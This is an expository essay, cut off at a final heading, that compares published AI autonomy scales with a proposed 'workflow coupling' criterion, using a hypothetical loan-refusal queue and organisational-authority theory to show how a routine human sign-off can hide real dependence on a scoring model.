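# Classifying AI autonomy by workflow coupling instead of formal human authority

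## Autonomy levels, human sign-off and default actions

An autonomy level describes how far an AI system acts without a person. A typical scale runs from systems that offer suggestions while a person does the work to systems that act on their own, with or without a person watching. Such scales are older than modern AI. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea machines, and the car industry defines levels of driving automation in the standard SAE J3016.

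The autonomy level assigned to systems that help to decide about loans, jobs or computer commands usually depends on *formal authority*, the recognised right to make or overrule a decision. A system gets a low level if a person must approve its every action, a higher one if the person may only veto, and a higher one still if the person only watches. A rival view holds that the level should depend on *workflow coupling*, which is how strongly the action taken depends on the system's output, given the surrounding defaults, burdens and habits. Workflow coupling is not yet an established term and has no founding paper. The view draws on automation research, data protection law and work on AI agents, though most of the people whose ideas it combines were addressing other questions.

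### What the levels are for

Product designers use autonomy levels to decide how often a system should consult its user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines the autonomy of an agent, meaning software built on AI models that takes actions in an environment such as a web browser, as the extent to which it is designed to operate without the user. The paper treats autonomy as a choice separate from the agent's capability. In its example, the model, tools and computer stay the same at every level, and so does the user's request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search queries. At level 3, the agent plans the research and may ask the user what the report should contain. At level 4, it chooses a format itself and asks only for confirmation. At level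 5, it delivers the finished report, and the user's only control is an emergency off-switch.

Risk rules use autonomy levels to decide how much control a system needs. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which companies use to sort their own agents into risk tiers, adopts the five levels from Feng and colleagues and demands more rigorous controls at the higher ones. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, lists autonomy among the factors that make errors more likely, because an agent that chooses its own steps is harder to predict. It counts reversibility separately, as a factor in impact. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) also separates the two, treating reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. An autonomy level is therefore at most one factor in a risk rating,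 and it can also mislead. Feng and colleagues judge that an agent that earns revenue unaided poses similar risks to one that needs a simple approval from its user to do the same, although the two are at different levels.

Applying the classification to liability is more speculative. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, a law on compensation for harm from AI systems, left out systems in which a human played a role. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) draws on the legal scholar Sandra Wachter to argue that this exclusion gave firms a reason to describe a system as having a "human in the loop" without saying what the human did. The EU withdrew the proposal in 2025, so no court had to rule on how much human involvement would have been enough for the exclusion to apply.

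Autonomy levels can also be used to describe products to the public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents. Chat assistants mostly fell between levels 1 and 3, and browser agents at 4 or 5. One product can cover much of the scale, with ordinary chat at level 1 and a "deep research" mode that can run at levels 3 to 5. The researchers worked from public documents, demos and correspondence with developers, and ran no experiments on the agents. Their grades therefore reflect how developers set up the products and don't measure how carefully customers read what they approve.

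Outside such indexes, the public often hears only the phrase "human in the loop". Wilson and colleagues call its loose use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, because it suggests safety but leaves out what the human contributes.

### Gates, veto windows and loops

In a hypothetical arrangement called the *refusal queue*, a lender runs every loan application through a scoring model. If the score is low, the software fills in a refusal letter, and a clerk must click "confirm" before the letter goes to the applicant.

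The *output* is what the AI system produces, here the score and the draft letter. The *default action* is what happens to an output if nobody acts on it further. In the refusal queue, the letter stays on the clerk's screen and the applicant hears nothing. The clerk's click is a *sign-off*, a recorded human approval that a procedure requires before an action takes effect. Requiring it makes this step a *gate*, a point where nothing proceeds until a person acts.

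The lender could swap the gate for a *veto window*, a period in which a person can stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. Each letter would then go out automatically after a delay unless the clerk stopped it. To *override* an output is to replace it with a different outcome, for instance by granting the loan despite the low score. The clerk can do that at a gate or during a veto window, and has the formal authority to do it even if the need never arises.

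The contrast between these two arrangements is central to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which uses it to give the loop phrases a stable meaning. A *human in the loop* is someone without whose contribution the process cannot produce a decision. A *human on the loop* stands outside a process that produces decisions by default, and can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The person on the loop must be able to step in before the output takes effect, however long or short the interval.

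Older scales treat this difference as one step among many. Baum and Laux point to two neighbouring levels in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's 2000 scale. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". If the operator is away, the computer does not act at level 5, but at level 6 it acts once the time to veto runs out.

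Few writers keep to definitions this strict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines a human as in the loop when approving each decision, on the loop when monitoring and intervening on exceptions, and over the loop when setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces "human in the loop" to three traditions. In aviation, the human's role was to prevent unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, it was to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, it was to supply feedback for further training. A vendor who promises a human in the loop might mean any of these.

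The loop metaphor comes from robotics. Wilson and colleagues find one of its earliest depictions in a diagram by Sheridan, in which signals run from a robot's sensors to a controller and instructions run back to its motors. An operator can sit inside that loop. A loan decision has no such return path, because nothing comes back to the scoring model after the lender sends the letter.

Even under the strict definition, being in the loop does not guarantee oversight. A mandatory approval is still a gate when it becomes routine, but Baum and Laux say that someone who clicks "approve" every time without real judgment is not overseeing anything. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of interfaces for people who supervise AI systems, adopts both the distinction and this view of rubber-stamping.

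### Three versions of the refusal queue

Keep the lender, the model, the clerk and the letter as they are, and change only the workflow.

- **Version (a).** The clerk reads the application and records "grant" or "refuse" before the software shows the score. High and low scorers arrive mixed together, since a queue of low scorers alone would give the score away. If the score was low, the draft letter now appears, and the clerk confirms or discards it without having to explain.
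- **Version (b).** The clerk opens the file and finds the refusal letter already filled in. One click confirms it. To grant the loan instead, the clerk must write a justification.
- **Version (c).** The letter goes out after 24 hours unless the clerk stops it.

An applicant might have a low score because her income is irregular, even though the clerk would accept her after reading the file alone. Under version (a), the clerk records "grant" before seeing the score, so she gets the loan unless the score changes the clerk's mind. Under version (b), the clerk sees a refusal on the screen first, so she gets the loan only if the clerk still decides in her favour and thinks the decision worth defending in writing. Under version (c), the outcome depends on whether the clerk opens her file within a day.

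An applicant whom the clerk would have refused anyway gets the same letter in all three versions. If the clerk and the model would nearly always have agreed, the lender could switch from one version to another and see almost no change in its refusals. The workflows produce different results only for applicants like the woman with the irregular income.

In versions (a) and (b), the same clerk makes the same click, with the same right to refuse, and the log shows the same human approval. A scale based on required approval therefore puts both at one level and version (c) at a higher one. But the score can influence the outcome much more in (b) than in (a). One reason is anchoring bias. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own. The justification box also encourages agreement, because the clerk has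 to write a paragraph to disagree but only click to agree. How much these pressures affect real clerks is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between lenders. A clerk who handles twenty files a day and likes to argue might override the score freely in version (b).

The default action alone does not separate (a) from (b) either. In both, a letter that nobody touches is not sent. But the clerk has to clear the queue eventually, and then the easiest way to do so matters more than what would happen if the clerk did nothing. A definition of workflow coupling therefore has to include effort and habits as well as defaults.

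Wilson and colleagues observe that levels of automation usually differ in sequencing (whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the human's contribution) and initiative (whether the machine acts unless someone stops it or waits for an instruction). Moving from (a) to (b) changes the sequence and makes disagreement harder, while moving from (b) to (c) gives the machine the initiative. A record of who signed shows only the change in initiative.

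The autonomy level could follow either the signature or the tie between score and letter. An auditor can check the signature in minutes, it gives the applicant a named person who answers for the refusal, and it does not vary with the clerk's workload. The tie is harder to establish, because someone has to find out what the clerk would have decided without the score. But the tie determines what happens to the woman with the irregular income, and the lender can tighten or loosen it by redesigning a screen, without changing anyone's authority. The choice may also depend on what the level is used for. A court looking for a responsible person has good reason to start from the signature, while a risk manager who wants to know how many wrong scores lead to wrong letters learns little from it.

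The question matters under two provisions of EU law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, so the lender needs to know whether the clerk's click takes a refusal outside that rule. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, through measures that match the system's "level of autonomy", among other things.

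## How existing autonomy scales assign a level

A lender that wanted to rate its scoring model's autonomy could choose from more than a dozen published scales. Nearly all of them range from a person doing the work to a machine doing it alone. But their levels are based on different criteria, so the same system can rank near the bottom of one scale and near the top of another.

### Scales from before AI agents

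*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out ten levels of dividing work between operator and computer. Later writers mostly use the wording in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers all the options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then tells the operator, at level 8 it tells the operator only on request, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts and ignores the operator.

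This scale measures three different things. The low levels differ in how far the computer narrows the choice, the middle levels in what has to happen before it acts, and the high levels in what the operator learns afterwards. Levels 5 and 6 differ only in the default, which is what happens if the operator does nothing. The best-known scale in the field has therefore graded workflows partly by their defaults from early on.

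Critics objected that a single scale hides differences between the parts of a job, so Parasuraman and his co-authors split a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level. A lender's software might collect bank records and compute a score without human help, propose a refusal that a clerk can reject, and leave posting the letter entirely to the clerk, and no single number would describe that arrangement. The model was meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, and Parasuraman and his colleagues stressed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Sheridan remarked in the same year that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

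An experiment with thirty subjects supports the objection. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes a simulated control task in which four functions (monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it) were divided between person and computer in various ways. The automation was also made to fail several times. People benefited most when the computer did the implementing, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, those who had not been involved in implementation recovered less well. Performance therefore depended on which functions the computer took over as well as on how much it did.

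Researchers disagree about how far such results apply to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that, in a meta-study of 18 experiments on automation, only four included any non-students. One of those four used military personnel on tasks outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the evidence does not support applying the results to complex work systems.

The car industry kept a single scale and was unusually explicit about what it measures. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) has six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. The level depends on the roles the design gives the human, the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, "not necessarily" on what each of them does. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on "still has the role of driver, even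 while s/he is neglecting it". By the same reasoning, a clerk who confirms every refusal without reading it still has the role of approver.

This rule is useful because a level based on conduct would change whenever the driver looked at a phone, and nobody could print the level in a manual. The level still changes with the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels during a trip. Hazard warnings have no level under the standard because they neither do any of the driving nor change the driver's role. A system that only showed a clerk a score would presumably have none either, even if the clerk always followed the score.

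The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 on the SAE scale depends on what happens when the human does nothing. In the older wording reproduced in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*, a Level 3 system relies on the driver to respond when it requests intervention, while a Level 4 system handles the situation even if the driver does not respond. The 2021 revision made this boundary less sharp. According to the organisation's magazine, SAE Update (2021), the revision clarified that a Level 3 system may also perform some of the fallback itself.

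Several writers on AI agents have borrowed from the vehicle model. *Levels of Autonomy*, by Smakman, Soder and colleagues, proposes a taxonomy of agents to help determine who is liable for harm, using the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as a case study.

### User roles and certificates

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, groups autonomy scales by whether they describe the tasks the agent performs, the agent's role towards the user, or the user's role towards the agent.

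Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator does the long-term planning. A collaborator shares the planning with the agent and can take over its work at any time. A consultant gives preferences and feedback to an agent that plans for itself, and may have no way to take control directly. An approver only has to step in when the agent is stuck or reaches a consequential action, and an observer can read the logs and use the off-switch. An operator also has to approve actions the agent proposes, but has much more to do besides that than an approver does.

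Feng and colleagues suggest using the levels to issue *autonomy certificates*, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications and environment. The developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would run private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers could check the certificate when deciding whether to let their own agents work with this one.

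A new tool or a new environment would require renewal. Feng and colleagues give the examples of an agent that gains the ability to edit a database and one that moves from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. In version (b) of the refusal queue, the requirement to justify every grant is a smaller change than either. It only makes it harder for the clerk to disagree and doesn't change the model or its tools, so a certifier could easily miss it.

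To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues propose an *assisted evaluation*:

1. Choose a threshold of accuracy or task completion.
2. Run the agent with no user involvement. If it reaches the threshold on all the main tasks, it is at level 5.
3. If it does not, add help of the kind typical of level 4, such as approvals and rejections, and run it again.
4. Keep adding involvement until the agent reaches the threshold, and use the record of that involvement to assign the level.

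The procedure finds the least help the agent needs to succeed. This is in tension with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability, since a clumsy agent designed to run alone would fail the early rounds and be assigned a low level. The procedure is also a poor measure of influence. In both (a) and (b), a tester could send correct refusals with a few clicks and no thought, and would record roughly the same involvement for each.

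### Tasks, tools and human intermediaries

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the SAE scale to agents in general. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, usually from a human "principal". The levels differ mainly in the share of the work the system can do. A system at A.0 depends entirely on the principal. At A.1 it can carry out one automated task, at A.2 a range of them, and at A.3 the majority, though it still needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it can do everything in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it can do everything without oversight.

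Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put causal impact on a separate scale, which they call efficacy. It combines how much an agent can change its environment with the type of environment. In a "mediated" environment, the agent affects the world only through people, who must interpret its outputs, decide or act. An agent with limited impact scores E.2 in a mediated environment and E.3 in a physical one, where it needs no human intermediary. Efficacy is closer to workflow coupling than the autonomy levels are, because it covers how an output leads to an effect. But it lowers the score equally for every human intermediary, whether that person deliberates for an hour or clicks in a second. They call the efficacy matrix a heuristic that needs adjusting for particular sectors.

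Morris and colleagues (2023) rank autonomy by the AI's role, which rises from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and finally agent. A consultant takes on a substantive role only when a human invokes it, while an expert drives the interaction and the human gives guidance or performs subtasks. Morris and colleagues expect higher levels to become possible as systems grow more capable, so they tie autonomy to capability more closely than Feng and colleagues do. They also attach risks to the levels. Lassiter and Bent report that the risk at the lowest level is over-reliance; for example, people who use AI writing tools may lose their own grammar and spelling skills. Even a system classed as a "tool" can therefore strongly influence what its user does.

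### Reading the level from the code

All the scales described so far depend on observing the system in use or on the designer's account of how it works. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried reading the code instead. They studied AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and rated applications as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two concern impact: the actions the agent can take and the environment it acts in. The other three concern oversight: how the agents interact, whether they consult a human, and how well people can monitor them.

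Each attribute has markers in the code. For human involvement, the main marker is the setting "human_input_mode". If it is "always", the agent seeks human input after every step and gets the lower rating. If it is "terminate", the rating is middle, and if it is "never", the rating is higher. Three researchers scored ten applications this way. On human involvement, they rated seven as higher, one as middle and two as lower. Agreement between the raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for human involvement. It was only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers add their own tools, which are hard to assess from the framework's settings.

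Code inspection is safe and takes few resources because nobody has to run the agent, and it could cover thousands of projects. It also showed how much defaults matter to developers, since most applications kept the framework's original oversight settings. But a setting is a poor guide to what users do. Cihon and colleagues say their method cannot assess the needs and competence of the intended users. They also leave open whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click.

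An agent with the "always" setting is blocked until someone answers, unless the developer has also given it an automatic reply, in which case it may continue after a delay. The same low rating can therefore cover both a gate and a veto window.

### Company and public-sector scales

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a scale that the oil company ExxonMobil developed for its own agents. This scale is the clearest example of assigning levels by formal authority. It rates what a system can do from C1 to C5 and what it may do from A1 to A5. The capability rating caps the permission rating, which reviewers then lower until they find the risk acceptable. At A1, people do the work and call on the agent for single tasks. At A2 the agent advises, at A3 it acts under supervision, at A4 it pursues goals within limits people set beforehand, and at A5 it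 acts within policies without routine supervision.

Zheng and colleagues compare this to an employee who is able to do a job but still has to ask first. They want engineers, lawyers and risk staff to assign the same level to the same system, and they want that level to still hold after the next model release. Permissions suit both aims better than estimates of influence would. At A3, however, an action can qualify if it requires approval, if people can reverse it, or if there is some other way of limiting the damage.

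*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) sets out three levels of autonomy for medical agents. The lowest, "assisted autonomy", includes agents that fill in report templates in advance, as long as a clinician confirms every decision. At the second level, the agent breaks up tasks and uses tools without prompting, and the clinician reviews the results before any clinical action. At the third, it runs whole workflows with minimal oversight.

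A scale for AI research can assign a high level to work with the same kind of human sign-off, because it measures who does the labour. The research group Epoch AI devised the scale's six levels of automation, AL0 to AL5, and the AI company Anthropic uses them to describe its own work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes "AI collaborates" (AL3) as a level where agents do large chunks of the work under close direction, while humans make the decisions and join the pieces together. In the more automated "AI leads", agents complete most of a task from a general request, while humans supervise, correct and approve the outputs. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

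The OECD uses four levels of "action autonomy", which Lassiter and Bent include in their compendium. With no action autonomy, the system makes recommendations and only a human decides whether to act. With low autonomy, the system suggests an action but proceeds only if a human approves. With medium autonomy, it acts unless a human stops it, and with high autonomy, it acts without human involvement. The change from low to medium matches the step from 5 to 6 on the older ten-level scale.

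Other official work gives the default less prominence. In 2005, the US standards agency NIST published levels for unmanned systems that also accounted for mission complexity and environmental difficulty. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) names similar factors and gives three competing scales as examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends "graduated autonomy", in which developers relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, instead of fixing the level in advance. The quality of the performance record then matters, because a long run of approvals is weak evidence of reliability if nobody was checking the agent's work.

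### The refusal queue on each scale

The table gives each scale's grade for the three versions of the refusal queue. In (a) the clerk decides before seeing the score, in (b) the clerk confirms a pre-filled refusal, and in (c) the clerk can only veto the refusal within a limited time. Most of these scales were made for other kinds of system, so some of the grades are judgement calls.

| Scale | What changes from level to level | (a) | (b) | (c) |
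|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, ten levels | Options offered, then conditions for acting, then reporting | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| SAE, by analogy | Role that the design gives to human and system | Same as (b) | Same as (a) | Higher |
| Feng and colleagues | User's role | 3 or 4 | 4 | Between 4 and 5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | Share of tasks done without the principal | A.3 | A.3 | A.4 |
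| Morris and colleagues | AI's role | Collaborator | Expert | Expert |
| Cihon and colleagues, human involvement | Whether the code makes the agent consult a person | Lower | Lower | Lower, if the delay is an automatic reply |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | What the organisation authorises | A3 | A3 | A3 or A4 |
| *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* | Agent's initiative and the clinician's review | 1 | 1 | 3 |
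| OECD | What the system needs from a human before acting | Low | Low | Medium |

Seven of the nine scales give (a) and (b) the same level. In both cases, the software sends the letter after a human approves it, and these scales have no place to record what the human had seen by then or how much work it would have been to refuse.

The two exceptions are the scales built around roles. On Feng and colleagues' scale, version (a) resembles level 3, where the agent asks for the user's preferences, because the clerk gives a view before seeing the software's. A rater who focused more on the final click could still put both versions at level 4. On Morris and colleagues' ladder, the software in (b) arguably "drives" the interaction and leaves the clerk a subtask, while in (a) the two contribute more equally. But this reading puts (b) and (c) at the same level, because the ladder has no level for a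 human who can only object.

The veto window is also hard to place on Feng and colleagues' scale. In (c) the agent does not wait for approval, so the clerk is not an approver, but the clerk can stop a single letter, which an observer cannot do. The ten-level scale, the OECD's four levels and an earlier scale by Simmler and Frischknecht (2021) all account for defaults and handle this case easily. The last of these, which Cihon and colleagues include in an appendix, has separate levels for a human who approves and a human who does not veto.

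If the lender dropped the justification requirement from (b), granting a loan would take the clerk no more effort than refusing it, and the clerk would probably grant loans more often. Every grade in the table would still be the same, even on the scales that respond to defaults.

Few of these authors would regard that as a failure, because none of them offers the level as a measure of how much a person's decision depends on the machine. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, SAE assigns roles to drivers without promising that they will fulfil them, and Zheng and colleagues set permissions. A designer or compliance officer may not need a measure of dependence. Feng and colleagues do list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open question for level 4, and Zheng and colleagues note that even an A2 agent, which only gives advice, can make human decisions worse. The problem arises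 when someone else treats the level as evidence of how much the human contributes, for example by requiring weaker safeguards for (b) than for (c) without checking how often the clerk in (b) disagrees.

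## Formal authority, causal necessity and real influence

A lender that says a person makes its loan decisions might mean that a clerk has the right to decide, which is formal authority. It might also mean that no letter goes out unless the clerk acts, which is causal necessity, or that the clerk's own judgement affects who gets a loan, which is real influence. These don't always occur together. An adviser may have great influence but no right to decide, and a clerk who confirms every draft unread is necessary for each letter without affecting who gets a loan.

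### Why a person with the right to decide approves a proposal

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". A person can have formal authority without real authority. Shareholders, for example, have limited control over a company's board. Top executives may dominate the board, and often rubber-stamp the projects of the divisions below them. Following the sociologist Max Weber, Aghion and Tirole attribute this to differences in information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but doesn't if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things.

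Their model has a principal (the superior) and an agent (the subordinate), who can carry out at most one of three or more projects. The projects all look alike at the start. Each would bring the principal a profit and the agent a private benefit, such as easier work or better career prospects, and either amount can be negative. If they do nothing, both get zero.

1. Both investigate. The principal learns the payoffs of all the projects with probability $E$, and the agent with probability $e$. Otherwise they learn nothing. A higher probability takes more effort.
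2. An informed agent recommends the project he likes best. An uninformed agent recommends doing nothing.
3. An informed principal chooses her own favourite, which is worth $B$ to her, whatever the agent recommends.
4. An uninformed principal could pick a project at random, but at least one would be so bad for her that this is worse than doing nothing. The agent's favourite is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$ is a number above 0 and up to 1 that measures how far their interests agree. Since $\alpha B$ is more than zero, she approves his proposal.

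Her expected payoff, after subtracting the cost of investigating, $g_P(E)$, is

$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E).$$

Suppose that the principal always has full formal authority but is informed in only 20% of cases, while the agent is informed in 90%. She then makes the choice herself in 20% of cases, approves his proposal while uninformed in 72%, and does nothing in 8%. In the simplest version of the model, with only two worthwhile projects, $\alpha$ is the probability that both people prefer the same one. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, then in half of that 72% she approves a project when she would have chosen the other one had she been informed.

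The principal could investigate more, but the gain may not justify the effort. Knowing the payoffs gains her $(1-\alpha e)B$, the difference between the payoff from her favourite project and what she can expect from relying on the agent. This gain shrinks as the agent becomes better informed and as their interests converge, so in this model a good subordinate gets less scrutiny than a poor one, and rubber-stamping is a sensible use of the principal's limited time.

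Several other things raise the agent's real authority. A principal with many subordinates has less attention for each. Urgency also raises it, because checking a proposal delays the profits from it, and a principal who trusts the agent enough approves at once. Paying the agent a share of the profit makes him work harder on proposals and gives her less reason to check them. Having several superiors can raise or lower the agent's real authority, because they may leave the checking to one another or catch more between them. A principal may also build a reputation for overruling only on important matters. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because she knows what she is giving up. Higher stakes and conflicting interests lower the agent's real authority, since both give the principal more reason to investigate.

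Formal authority can still matter when the principal knows little. Aghion and Tirole point out that it becomes completely ineffective in their basic model only because the principal would accept any of the serious projects rather than none. If one of those projects would lose her money, she can withhold approval until the agent gives her verifiable evidence that the proposed project is not that one.

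In the refusal queue, the clerk can be treated as the principal and the scoring model as the agent. A clerk with too many files to read has good reason to confirm the drafts if the scores are usually right. Version (a) raises $E$ by design because the clerk judges the application before seeing the score. Version (b) pre-fills the refusal, so the clerk can skip the file. Overruling the draft also takes extra work in this version, whereas an informed principal in the basic model can overrule the agent without any.

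Aghion and Tirole consider such a cost in an extension where the agent may start a project without approval and the principal must bear the cost to stop it later. She stops it only if enough is at stake, and otherwise lets it continue even if she knows of a better one. The veto window in version (c) resembles this, and the justification box in (b) works in much the same way. A clerk who has read the file and would grant the loan may still confirm the refusal because writing a paragraph of explanation is too much trouble. Giving the clerk better information would not be enough to solve that problem.

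Aghion and Tirole find that a principal can benefit from being too busy to interfere, because an agent who expects to be overruled puts in less effort. This part of the theory does not apply to software, since a scoring model does not improve when a clerk stops checking its output. The theory is also mainly deductive, illustrated with examples from companies, and Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that systematic evidence on real authority is hard to find. They report growing support among legal specialists for considering real authority when assigning liability. On that view, a parent company with few subsidiaries should bear more responsibility for what each one does than a parent with many.

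### Being necessary for an output

Baum and Laux distinguish human roles by whether the process needs the person's contribution to produce a decision, regardless of what the person knows. They call the role of a person in the loop constitutive, because no run of the process can "effectively generate a decision output" without that person's contribution. They call the role of a person on the loop corrective, because every default run, meaning one in which nobody outside the process steps in, produces a decision.

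The word "effectively" is meant to cover sign-offs, including routine ones. The clerk is therefore in the loop in versions (a) and (b), even after confirming a thousand letters without reading them, and on the loop in version (c). A clerk in (c) who reads a file and lets the refusal go out makes no causal difference to that letter, although Baum and Laux say that such watching still has value because the clerk would have stopped a bad one. A clerk who stops a letter and grants the loan is necessary for that outcome, but the process as a whole still runs without the clerk.

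The answer also depends on how one defines the process. In Baum and Laux's example, a driver who must confirm each lane change is in the loop for lane changes but on the loop for the route, which the car chooses unless the driver overrides it. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to interrupt, so the driver can at most adjust its sensitivity beforehand. A lender could likewise define its process as "scoring applicants", which needs no clerk, or as "refusing loans", which needs one in (a) and (b).

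This is the clearest alternative to classification by workflow coupling. Like the coupling view, it is based on how an output leads to an action, not on job titles. A gate is easy to audit, as a signature is, and it is also a safeguard. If the scoring model malfunctioned and gave everyone a low score during a week when the clerk was away, version (b) would leave the letters unsent, but version (c) would refuse every applicant.

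But it does not distinguish (a) from (b), because causal necessity concerns whether a letter goes out, not who gets one. Baum and Laux recognise that people in the same causal position can think in different ways, so they add a second dimension. Human and machine are "complementary" if the person could in principle form the same judgement by independent means, as when a judge weighs a risk score alongside the facts of a case. They are "hybrid" if the judgement could not have the same content without the system, as when a surgeon sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality display. This dimension does not clearly separate (a) from (b) either. The clerk in (b) could read the file and reach an independent view, so clerk and system count as complementary even if the clerk never does so.

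For Baum and Laux, a human overseer must be systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor an AI's operations and intervene if necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks it creates. Rubber-stamping therefore does not count as oversight. They treat oversight as an on-the-loop role and use it to contrast the AI Act's oversight rule with the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. If a clerk both confirms letters and supervises the scoring model, confirming letters can weaken the critical distance needed for supervision. As remedies, they propose having someone independent review patterns across many decisions and designing software that shows where the clerk's judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

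Baum and Laux's disagreement with the coupling view is therefore narrower than it first appears. Both positions give grounds for criticising a clerk who confirms everything. Baum and Laux would still describe that clerk as in the loop and would criticise the arrangement in a separate assessment of oversight, whereas someone applying the coupling view would assign the system a higher autonomy level.

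### When disagreement needs a reason

Neither account reports what happens in workplaces. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States who regularly used software that makes or informs decisions. Six were doctors and five worked in banking. The researchers grouped the other five under "management", a category that included two crew members at a chain, a recruiting director and a marketing manager. Each interview took place at work, lasted about 90 minutes and included a demonstration of the system. The researchers then compared who issued the important decisions, who could contest them, who had to explain them and who bore the consequences when something went wrong.

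They found three roles for the AI. In healthcare it was an *assistant*, which flagged anomalies or suggested diagnoses while doctors made the final decision. In finance it was an *arbiter*, which approved or denied loans through automated underwriting, and bankers passed the result on to customers. In the third group it was a *manager*, which assigned shifts and tasks or made recommendations that became the expected course of action.

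Lee and colleagues counted a system that only made recommendations as a manager if the organisation expected workers to follow them and workers had to justify departing from them. In the assistant cases, by contrast, evaluating and overriding the output was a normal part of the job. The recruiting director said the team usually went along with the AI's recommendation, and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

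By this test, the software is an assistant in version (a) of the refusal queue and a manager in version (b), although the clerk has the same formal authority and is equally necessary in both. Version (c) is closer to the arbiter role if the clerk has to explain letters that went out automatically. The match is imperfect because the clerk can stop a letter, whereas the bankers had few ways to change a decision.

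This account is the closest of the three to workflow coupling, but defining a role by expectations does not show how often people meet them. One crew member said that staff followed the scheduling system for a while after someone came to check on them, then went back to working as they liked. Even then, the system was still a manager in Lee and colleagues' sense. Conversely, a doctor who is free to override an assistant might follow it almost every time. The interviews cannot show how often either happens.

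Lee and colleagues use the term *accountability-authority asymmetry* for cases where workers remain accountable for outcomes after authority over them has shifted partly or fully to an AI system. They use "authority" to mean issuing the decision that counts, and "accountability" to mean having to justify it, explain it or absorb its consequences. The bankers showed this asymmetry most clearly. One pointed out that rejected customers asked the banker for the reason because they could not ask the system. A loan officer could not explain why two friends in very similar situations got different answers. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. Their experience suggested that the system had missed something important in these cases, but they had little means of adding the missing context.

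Everyone in those banks knew the system made the decision. In version (b) the same asymmetry would be harder to see, because the log names the clerk as the person who decided. On paper, the clerk has both authority and accountability. If the clerk confirms drafts without knowing enough to question them, Aghion and Tirole would say that the clerk does not hold the real authority.

The study gives these distinctions limited support. Each role came mainly from one occupation, so Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether doctors felt free to disagree because of how the software fitted into their work or because they were doctors. They did not interview employers, developers, customers or patients. A second researcher checked the labelling of part of the interview material for consistency, and agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86), but the three roles came from the team's interpretation. Sixteen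 interviews can show that such arrangements exist and how workers experience them, but not how common the arrangements are.

### An emperor and his drafters

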